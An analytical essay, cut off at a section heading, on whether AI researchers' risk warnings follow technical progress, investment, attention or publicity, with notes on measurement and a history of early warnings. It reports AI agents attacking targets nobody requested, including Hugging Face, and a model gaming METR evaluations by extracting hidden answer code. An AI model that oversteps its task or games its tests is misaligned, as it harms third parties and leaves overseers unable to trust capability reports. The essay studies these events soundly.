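# When AI Researchers Warn: The Timing of Risk Warnings Against Technical Progress, Investment and Hype

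## The question and the four possible answers

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned the public about the dangers of their own field since the 1950s, from unemployment to the loss of human control over machines. Critics have long suspected that these warnings rise and fall with AI investment and opportunities for publicity more than with what the machines can do. Because that suspicion is partly about timing, dated records of what researchers said, what AI systems could do, and who was raising money can help assess it.

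An appeal made in September 2026 fits either account, because either the technology or a planned stock listing could have prompted it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Anthropic was then preparing its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a public exchange. It reportedly hoped for a valuation of about $2 trillion, roughly as much as the ten highest earlier technology IPOs combined, according to the Hindustan Times.

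Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons, both about the technology. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Others looked for a business motive. The title of Hong (2026), *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. Huang has business interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and was due to take part in Anthropic's $26 billion private share placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

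The dates do not settle the question. Anthropic sent confidential draft papers for the listing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, according to The Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic files confidential draft papers for proposed IPO in US*. That was before the Hugging Face attack. The essay came out on 12 September, Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The essay therefore came after the plan to list and after the events that Amodei gave as reasons. Amodei (2026) renewed the call on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This is weak evidence against the idea that the warning was only a way of selling shares, since Anthropic had sold them by then. But the seven founders still had an interest in the company's value after the listing, because they held about 10% of it, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the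 IPO price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

### Terms

A *warning* here means a dated public statement by an identifiable person or group that AI may cause serious harm. Private doubts and complaints that AI works badly do not count. In September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon, who had left the industry after working at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

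Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. This meets the definition because it is a dated public statement of possible harm. But the share listing determined its timing, and the company had a legal reason to make it. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told the Hindustan Times that such disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud. Any count of warnings needs to treat such statements separately. Otherwise, warnings will appear to follow money simply because companies file disclosures when they sell shares.

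A *researcher* is someone who does or has done technical AI work, such as Coxon. Amodei, who joined the field in 2014, also fits this definition, but company chiefs with a technical background form a separate group because they have much more to gain or lose from what they say.

*Technical progress* means what AI systems can newly do, as benchmarks, demonstrations or incidents show. Incidents are included because an accident can reveal an ability just as a test can. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the essayist Scott Alexander, gives a simple example of progress. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. GPT-4 could, and in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

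The *investment cycle* is the rise and fall of public and private money going into AI. Private investment reached around $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times its 2013 level, according to figures cited in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024). By June 2026, Anthropic alone had raised $65 billion in a single round. Investor sentiment can also change within weeks. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, but at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

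A *hype cycle* is a rise of expectations beyond what a technology delivers, followed by disappointment. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early artificial neural network, went through one. In 1957 Rosenblatt expected such devices to form concepts, translate languages and sift military intelligence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the perceptron's limits, showing that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute even "one or the other, but not both". An *AI winter* is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. Historians usually date one to the mid-1970s and another to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chauvet (2018) writes in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* that a sceptical review of academic AI research by the mathematician James Lighthill started the earlier winter.

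Chauvet thought these reversals came at almost regular intervals, with philosophers' critiques arriving in 1958, 1988 and 2018. Unlike the first two rounds, the third was followed by steep rises in both funding and capability, so we can't assume a slump follows a boom without checking the record.

The *attention cycle* is the rise and fall of news coverage and public interest in a subject. In the week before Amodei's essay, fear of AI catastrophe spread from Silicon Valley to evening news broadcasts and dinner-table conversations. Attention differs from hype because people can pay close attention to something they expect to go badly, but the two can overlap. Thais defines AI hype as any claim about AI's performance or capabilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. That definition covers exaggerated claims about what a dangerous machine can do as well as exaggerated sales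 pitches.

### Four hypotheses

According to the *technology hypothesis*, warnings follow technical progress. People who work on AI speak up because they see new abilities and worrying accidents before others do. If so, warnings should cluster in the weeks and months after major advances and incidents, regardless of funding, and many should come from people with nothing to sell. Amodei explains his own timing this way. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control stronger ones. But other people looked at the same models and did call for a pause that year. Technical progress may determine when a warning first becomes plausible, while other factors still have considerable influence on who speaks and when.

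The *money hypothesis* holds that warnings follow investment because the speakers gain from them, though not necessarily in cash. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the push for a slowdown "self-serving" and argued that it would protect leading American companies from Chinese and open-source rivals. This is a charge of *regulatory capture*, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. If the hypothesis is right, warnings should increase after money arrives, even in years with little technical news, and come mainly from people who stand to benefit.

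Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's call and said on the same day that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". The two companies supported the same warning but made opposite decisions about listing. The comparison is of limited use, however, because OpenAI had already indicated that it would probably not be ready before 2027, so it gave up little by ruling out 2026. Burry counted the delay as part of the marketing.

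Investment can also discourage people from giving warnings. Thais describes a "novelty trap", in which plentiful funding and impatient investors reward researchers for exaggerating the speed and inventiveness of their work and for playing down safety concerns. If investment leads some people to warn and others to stay quiet, the total number of warnings could stay flat even if investment strongly affected both groups.

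The *attention hypothesis* is that researchers warn at a fairly steady rate, but the public hears only the warnings that fall in a boom. If so, the number of warnings per researcher should stay roughly level through booms and winters while news coverage of them rises and falls. The measure has to be per researcher because a field that grows tenfold will produce more warnings even if nobody in it becomes more worried. The careers of people now in the news offer some support. Amodei took part in work on AI's risks as early as 2016, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that laboratory chiefs had warned of existential risks throughout the AI boom. But this evidence comes from a boom. The strongest evidence would be warnings from lean years that few people noticed, which a search of newspaper archives will tend to miss.

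The last answer, the *advertising hypothesis*, is that warnings come first and draw investment. A warning that a product might threaten humanity also implies that the product is very powerful, which may appeal to investors. Investment should then rise after warnings, especially in the companies whose people issue them. Huang argued the reverse on a podcast, saying that messages about the end of the world were scaring people away from investing in AI, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*. He also said there that company chiefs who ask for regulation are "deeply conflicted". Both complaints could be right if the chiefs want favourable rules rather than capital, but their warnings would then be putting investors off, contrary to the hypothesis.

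| Hypothesis | What moves first | What an AI winter should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A new ability or an incident | Warnings continue wherever progress does | Warnings multiply in years without notable advances |
| Money | Investment, or a plan to raise it | Few warnings | Most warnings come from people with nothing to gain |
| Attention | Coverage rises; warnings stay level | As many warnings per researcher, with less coverage | Warnings per researcher jump in booms |
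| Advertising | Warnings | Funding recovers after a run of warnings | Investment stays flat or falls after warnings |

The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that critics were already accusing Amodei of "doom marketing" in June 2026. Critics who use the phrase often combine the money and advertising hypotheses, but the two predict opposite orders of events. Which hypothesis fits a warning can depend on the date chosen for the money. The September essay came after Anthropic's confidential filing in June but before the sale of shares in November. Someone who warns in the hope of a future sale has a financial motive even though the warning comes before the money. A study therefore has to date the plan to raise money as well as the raising of it, and companies often keep such plans secret.

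### Why the hypotheses are hard to separate

All four answers can be true at once, of different people or even of the same warning. Amodei may have written his essay because of the Hugging Face attack, found a large audience because of the coming IPO, and also helped Anthropic's business. Thais argues that technology, media coverage, public perception and regulation influence one another in cycles. In such a cycle, what came first depends on where one starts counting. Warnings can also prompt other warnings. Coxon's resignation on 9 September helped bring fears about AI into the mainstream, and Amodei's essay appeared three days later.

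The larger obstacle is that progress and money have mostly risen together since the early 2010s. Better systems attract investment, which pays for the computers and staff needed to build still better ones. If a new model alarms researchers and excites investors in the same month, warnings and investment will rise together even though neither caused the other. The model is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Any series that rose over the same years, such as the number of people working in AI, would match the warnings about as well.

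The informative periods are those when investment and technical progress diverge. AI winters are the obvious candidates, provided some technical work kept advancing while funding shrank. An accident that surprises both investors and researchers is another, because nobody could have planned a fundraising round around it.

### Timing, truth and sincerity

Even a complete answer about timing would not settle whether a warning is true or whether its author believes it. Anthropic's listing fixed the date of the statement in its prospectus that AI might outrun oversight, but whether AI will do so depends on AI and its overseers, so a well-timed warning may still be true. Similarly, if Huang were right about the motives of the people calling for a slowdown, that would not show that the chance of disaster is zero.

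A sincere warning may be false, and it may also follow incentives. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes people who begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a public position, they feel obliged to stay consistent with it. Such people believe what they say at every step, but their warnings would still rise and fall with the attention available, so a correlation between warnings and rewards does not prove bad faith.

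Observers often judge sincerity by sacrifice, because people who give something up for a claim probably believe it. At first sight, Amodei's call seemed to involve a large sacrifice. It risked a lower valuation or a postponed IPO, and it gave anyone who might later sue the company something to use against it. Yet the Hindustan Times judged that none of his proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic's business, because its models were already more than capable enough for most of its paying customers. It added that a pause might even help Anthropic if it also bound the makers of cheaper open-source models. Olle Häggström (2026), a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, attacked the proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* for requiring too little sacrifice. He was scornful of Anthropic's promise in November to wait 14 days before using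 each new frontier model for research on improving its successors.

People also disagree about how large a given sacrifice is. When Anthropic described the dangers of an unreleased model, the podcast host Robert Wiblin treated the decision to withhold it as a sacrifice of hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the source of that figure and interprets the whole episode as promotion ahead of the IPO, for a model that was not ready anyway. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal records to settle this.

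A speaker's motive has some bearing on how much to believe a claim, and it matters more when nobody else can check the claim. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, so readers need not rely on Amodei's account of what happened. His estimate that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet rests much more on his own judgement, so his stake in the company is a fair reason to want a second opinion.

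## How warnings, technical progress and investment are measured

Finding out whether warnings in general follow technology or money requires dated series of warnings, technical progress and investment, since examining speakers' motives one at a time cannot show it. Whoever builds these series has to make choices, some of which can create a false pattern in the data or hide a real one.

### Counting warnings

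Warnings appear in open letters, research papers, testimony to legislatures, resignation statements and interviews, and their dates mean different things. A paper may come out a year after its authors became worried. Witnesses testify when a committee invites them, and people often talk about danger in an interview because a journalist asked. Warnings in testimony and interviews will therefore tend to rise with public attention, even if researchers' opinions stay the same. Surveys of researchers' beliefs avoid this problem, but they do not show when people decide to speak.

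Open letters are also hard to count, because a letter with a thousand signatures could count as one warning or a thousand. It is safer to count the letter once and list the signatories separately, since few of them chose its date.

A coding sheet is a form on which readers record the same facts about every statement. This one has seven entries and is filled in for two statements from autumn 2026.

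| Entry | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 September 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Speaker | Company chief with a technical background | The company itself |
| Employer | Anthropic | Does not apply |
| Financial stake | Founder's shares, with a listing in preparation | Sale of its own shares |
| Type of harm | AI agents acting outside human control | Unpredictable behaviour; progress outrunning oversight |
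| Stated reason | AI speeding up AI development; the Hugging Face attack | Disclosure of risks to investors |
| Action asked for | That companies slow the improvement of their models | None |

The financial stake is the hardest entry to fill in, because companies rarely publish what their employees own and people who resign may keep their shares. Coders therefore have to record "unknown" separately from "none". If they record unknown stakes as "none", they will count too many warnings as disinterested, which favours the technology hypothesis. They also have to take the stated reason from the speaker's own words, because guessing at the real reason means assuming one of the hypotheses is correct.

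Two coders will sometimes disagree. The percentage of statements on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability, because they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 statements and decide whether each gives a specific technical event as its reason. Both answer yes for 30 statements and no for 55. The first coder alone answers yes for another 10, and the second alone for another 5. They agree on 85 statements, so pₒ is 0.85. The first coder answers yes 40% of the time and the second 35%. At those rates, chance would produce two yeses in 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 of cases and two noes in 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, so pₑ is 0.53. Kappa is then 0.32 / 0.47, or about 0.68. Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 that values from 0.61 to 0.80 be called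 "substantial" agreement, though they admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary.

Kappa is most useful for rare answers. Suppose the coders now look for statements that ask for a complete halt to AI development. They agree on 2 that do and 90 that don't, and each finds 4 that the other rejects. They agree 92% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.29, because two people who nearly always answer no will often agree regardless of what the statements say. Even a high kappa does not show that the coders are right. If both know that a speaker runs a company about to sell shares, the same suspicion may bias them both, so it helps to hide the speaker's name and the date from whoever codes the stated reason.

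The choice of which statements to include can distort the results more than disagreement over how to code them. Most people listing AI warnings would start with the ones they remember, which are the ones newspapers covered. The warnings on such a list will therefore cluster in periods of high public attention, even if researchers warned at a steady rate. Attention tends to be high when money is plentiful, so the list would also appear to support the money hypothesis.

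Chauvet's 30-year cycle shows how easily a few well-known episodes can suggest a pattern. The critics in its three rounds mostly argued that AI did not work as advertised, so few of their statements would count as warnings here. The starting date of 1958 is also doubtful. The main evidence for it, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, came out in 1965, and Chauvet dates the start of Dreyfus's campaign to the early sixties. Starting in 1965 would make the gaps between rounds 23 and 30 years. Chauvet also does not count Minsky and Papert's 1969 book or Lighthill's review in the 1970s as separate rounds, although both badly damaged the field's reputation.

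A better method is to choose the sources before reading them. For example, a researcher could read every presidential address to a professional society, or every AI-related hearing of one legislative committee, and record the statements without a warning as well as those with one. This will miss some important warnings, but in both booms and winters.

### Benchmarks, indices and time horizons

The simplest measure of technical progress is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show which is better. Scores can also rise without real progress. Thais cites work by Niven and Kao on the language model BERT, which did well on a test of argument comprehension by exploiting statistical cues in the test data. She also recalls that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition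 benchmark, to use the result in its marketing. In that case a commercial motive distorted the measure of progress, so the data on technical progress and investment were no longer independent.

Epoch AI, a research group, introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 to get around saturation. The index combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the same calculation can estimate both the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to receive an index value.

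The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, like the Celsius scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Readers can compare that 20-point gap with the gap between two other models, but the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete.

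The main drawback for a study of timing is that old values can change. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result can slightly change the value of a model from years earlier. A researcher who wants to know which values people could have seen in 2025 needs a copy saved that year. Developers may also publish only their best scores. Epoch AI reduces this problem by adding its own tests and results from independent leaderboards, but it can't fully correct for models tuned to do well on particular benchmarks.

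METR's measure has a more natural unit. Its staff pay skilled professionals to carry out software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and record how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a fitted curve gives the chance of success for each human completion time, and the 50% time horizon is the point at which that chance is one half. A simplified form of the curve is

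chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model would succeed on 75% of 40-minute tasks and 25% of six-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work and not how long an AI system can run, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The professionals also come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than of an experienced employee's.

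*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method in 2025, put the horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since revised its figures. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026. On the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A researcher testing whether warnings follow faster progress could therefore get different results from the figures available in December 2025 and those available in February 2026, even though the models were the same.

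Measurement has become even harder as models have improved. METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, the estimated horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

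The time horizon is therefore useful for comparing 2020 with 2025, but poor for judging whether capability jumped in a particular month of 2026. To identify such a jump, a study also needs dated demonstrations and incidents. The terms of METR's access to models are another weakness of the series. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, and it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

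### When insiders knew

Most progress series date an advance by a model's release, although its developers saw the results earlier. GPT-5.6 has several possible dates. OpenAI showed the US government what the models could do before launching them. On 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it gave a small group of trusted partners access at the government's request. It published the full account of its safety work, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July. METR's report came out on the day of the preview. A time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, so METR's staff had probably been working with the model since mid-June or earlier. OpenAI's own researchers must have seen it before that.

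Dating advances by public release can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose an employee sees an alarming result in May and warns the public in early June, before the model is released. The data will then place the warning before the advance that caused it. If the company raises money in July, the sequence looks like what the advertising hypothesis predicts, a warning followed by investment. The error is larger for models that companies never release, because they have no release date.

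One remedy is to record two dates for each advance: the earliest date insiders could plausibly have known of it and the date the public learned of it. A result that holds with both dates is much more convincing. The coding sheet should also record whether the speaker had inside access, since a university researcher and a laboratory employee may learn of the same advance months apart. Incidents also need two dates, one for the event and one for its disclosure.

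### Following the money

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives yearly investment figures starting in 2013. The figures come from the data company Quid and combine private investment, such as venture capital, with mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Corporate investment in AI, worldwide ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
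|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

Private investment, which excludes acquisitions, is usually the better measure for this question, because an acquisition mainly pays a company's former owners and need not fund new work. Acquisitions made up $214.4 billion of total investment in 2025. Private investment fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $113.0 billion in 2022 and $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $151.5 billion in 2024 and $344.7 billion in 2025.

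These numbers change between editions too. Quartz reported from an earlier edition that corporate investment was $276.1 billion in 2021 and $189.6 billion in 2022. The 2026 figures for those years are about a third higher, while the figure for 2018 is the same in both. The estimate of private investment in 2021 has risen from about $93.5 billion, as reported by AIhub (2022), to $145.4 billion. (Thais gives the $93.5 billion as the figure for 2022, but it is for 2021.) One likely reason is that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which Our World in Data notes can raise the figures for particular years. Anyone who combines figures from different editions may therefore see a rise or fall in investment that didn't happen.

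A few large deals can also make up much of a year's total. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was almost 12% of that year's private investment. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) cautions that interest rates and investor sentiment can move the series for reasons unrelated to AI. Central banks' sharp rate increases are a plausible explanation for some of the fall after 2021.

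The private series also leaves out state money, an omission that matters most for China. Stanford HAI counts $131.8 billion of private investment there from 2013 to 2025, and cites an estimate that government guidance funds put another $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

For earlier decades, most of the measurable investment is public money. AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s depended largely on government grants, above all from ARPA, the US defence department's research agency, later renamed DARPA. This funding is recorded in budgets and contracts, but agencies often filed AI under broader headings such as computing, so the total depends on which programmes a historian includes. *Strategic Computing*, a 2002 history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts DARPA's extra spending on the pursuit of machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993 at about $1 billion. Grants and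 venture capital do not belong on one continuous line, so it is safer to look for rises and falls within each period.

The private funding series excludes companies' own spending on data centres, which has outgrown private funding since about 2023. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and at over $515 billion for the first nine months. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, from a Turkish finance site, gives $496.7 billion for the same companies and months. The two totals may differ because they treat leased equipment differently. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* includes Oracle and gives $230.4 billion for the latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier.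 All these totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

Capital spending is especially useful for studying timing because companies announce their plans on known dates. The four companies' guidance for 2026 rose from over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. By October the top of the range had fallen to $740 billion because Microsoft lowered its figure after other firms were late delivering computing capacity, not because confidence had faded. Adding capital spending to private funding would count some money twice, because AI companies spend much of what they raise from investors on renting the data centres that the capital spending pays for.

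Valuations respond faster than any of these series, but they are easy to misread. When OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, investors bought about 13% of the company, and the price they paid for that stake set the valuation of the whole company. Anthropic's valuation of $183 billion in September 2025 came from the sale of about 7%. Neither company had a public share price at the time, so its valuation stayed fixed until the next deal, even if opinions of it changed. A jump in valuation on the day of a funding round may therefore reflect several months of news.

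### Gartner's hype cycle

Writers on AI often date its booms with the hype cycle, a chart that the technology research and consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. The curve climbs from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", then rises gently to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner draws the same curve for every technology, and its analysts decide where each technology belongs on it and how many years it needs to reach the plateau. The vertical axis, which Gartner labelled "visibility" in early versions and later "expectations", has no units. Because the curve is fixed in advance, the charts themselves cannot show whether technologies follow it.

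In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert reviewed studies that tested whether technologies follow the hype cycle. They traced its curve to a combination of a bell-shaped wave of enthusiasm and an S-shaped rise in the technology's maturity. The studies used news coverage and other proxies to measure expectations. Some technologies showed a clear peak and fall, while others did not follow the expected path.

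In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful had moved along the hype cycle curve roughly as drawn, and dozens had appeared in only one year. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Rises followed by falls are therefore fairly common, but the recovery that Gartner draws for every technology is far from certain.

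AI investment since 2013 only partly fits Gartner's curve. The corporate total fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, which looks like a trough, but by 2025 it was 61% above the earlier peak, whereas Gartner draws the plateau well below the peak. Investment also reached its low point at an odd time, in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when public expectations of AI were rising fast. Gartner put generative AI at the peak that year and had moved it into the trough by 2025, when private investment in generative AI companies more than tripled. Gartner could reply that businesses had grown disappointed with the tools while investors remained keen. That may be true, but it would mean the chart cannot be used to measure investment.

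Gartner's hype cycle is not much better as a measure of hype to compare with warnings. Analysts who place a technology at the peak have presumably noticed how much people are talking about it, and some of the talk about AI consists of warnings. A finding that warnings cluster around Gartner's peak would therefore be partly circular.

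## Warnings from 1950 to 2022

Histories of AI repeatedly discuss about a dozen warnings from before 2023, few enough to compare each with the technology and funding of its time. A list of remembered warnings favours years when the public was paying attention. But several of these warnings reached almost nobody when they first appeared, which makes them especially useful for distinguishing between the hypotheses. In this section, a *boom* is a period when money for AI, or for computing in general, was rising fast, a *bust* is one when it had recently fallen, and *between* covers all other periods.

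### The first computers

In the mid-1940s, newspapers reported that room-sized computers could rapidly go from "the controlled monster" to "the monster in control", according to *Mocking AI Panic*, an essay on the parallels with the 2010s. Newspapers were alarmed about thinking machines before researchers were, and before any computer had done anything that people would now call AI.

Alan Turing, then at the University of Manchester, gave a milder warning on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he asked what would become of people if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. He said they would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still cut the power. He thought the danger was not near, but that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on a BBC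 discussion programme, where he said he expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and at some stage "take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments).

Turing's argument did not depend on the Ferranti Mark 1, which had just replaced Manchester's prototype computer. He argued that a digital computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour is calculable, so if the brain is such a machine, a large enough computer with the right program could imitate it. He thought this would take a computer at least a hundred times the size of Manchester's, and nobody knew how to write the program. Money does not explain his timing either, because AI research had no budget that he could have hoped to increase.

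Few people heard his May talk. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the typical audience for a talk on that station at about 90,000, when popular programmes on the BBC's other stations drew a few million. The talk was one of five by computer pioneers, and the other speakers mostly assured listeners that they were not building electronic brains. His second talk did not appear in print until 1996.

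In 1949 the *New York Times* asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for an essay on the machine age. He predicted an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. The editor wanted to combine two drafts, Wiener declined, and the newspaper dropped the essay. It went unnoticed until Markoff (2013) wrote about it. A count of warnings in the newspaper's 1949 archive would therefore miss Wiener's warning.

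Wiener's next major warning drew on a draughts program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored positions by adding up weighted features, such as how many pieces each side had, and adjusted the weights after studying which positions had led to wins. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, a machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. He first gave the paper as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed it on 6 May 1960.

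Wiener concluded that people could lose control of a machine no more intelligent than themselves, because it might act faster than they could understand it. A learning machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country it was defending. People therefore had to be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. Freethink notes that the lecture made headlines. Wiener had little to gain from it financially, and he had publicly refused to help with military research since 1947. Government funding for AI was only beginning, since ARPA did not open its computing office until 1962.

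Samuel answered in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that it has no will and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer. Samuel had written the draughts program that alarmed Wiener, but it did not worry him. He did not change his mind after retiring from IBM in 1966, though the company sold computers and had a reason to calm its customers, which might account for his original reply. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments written around 1981, he still complained of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

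The most influential warning of the 1960s appeared in a paper that argued for building ultraintelligent machines. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, reasoned that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Each generation of machines could then build a more capable one, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated 1965) opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good on humanity's last invention usually leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

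The year 1965 is also misleading, because Good (1962) had already predicted "an explosive development in science" once a machine could design its successor. Barrat traces the idea to 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate Rosenblatt's perceptron, but Muehlhauser finds it in a 1959 lecture, also for IBM and also about perceptrons. Barrat is therefore probably right about the technical inspiration but wrong about the year. A dataset that dates the warning to 1965 places it in the middle of the 1960s funding boom, although Good had the idea before the boom began.

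Good later became much more worried. In a biographical note for a 1998 award, he wrote that he suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and few people knew of it until Barrat found a copy after Good's death.

During the boom, most AI researchers were enthusiastic or reassuring. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, described public fears of unemployment and human inferiority for *Fortune* and asked researchers for their assessment. Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion,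 although the article's own prices and quantities give between $10 billion and $1 trillion. Few researchers warned of risks even though money was plentiful and expectations were high, which counts against a simple version of the money hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that researchers then depended on government grants, which talk of disaster would hardly have helped them win.

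### The first winter

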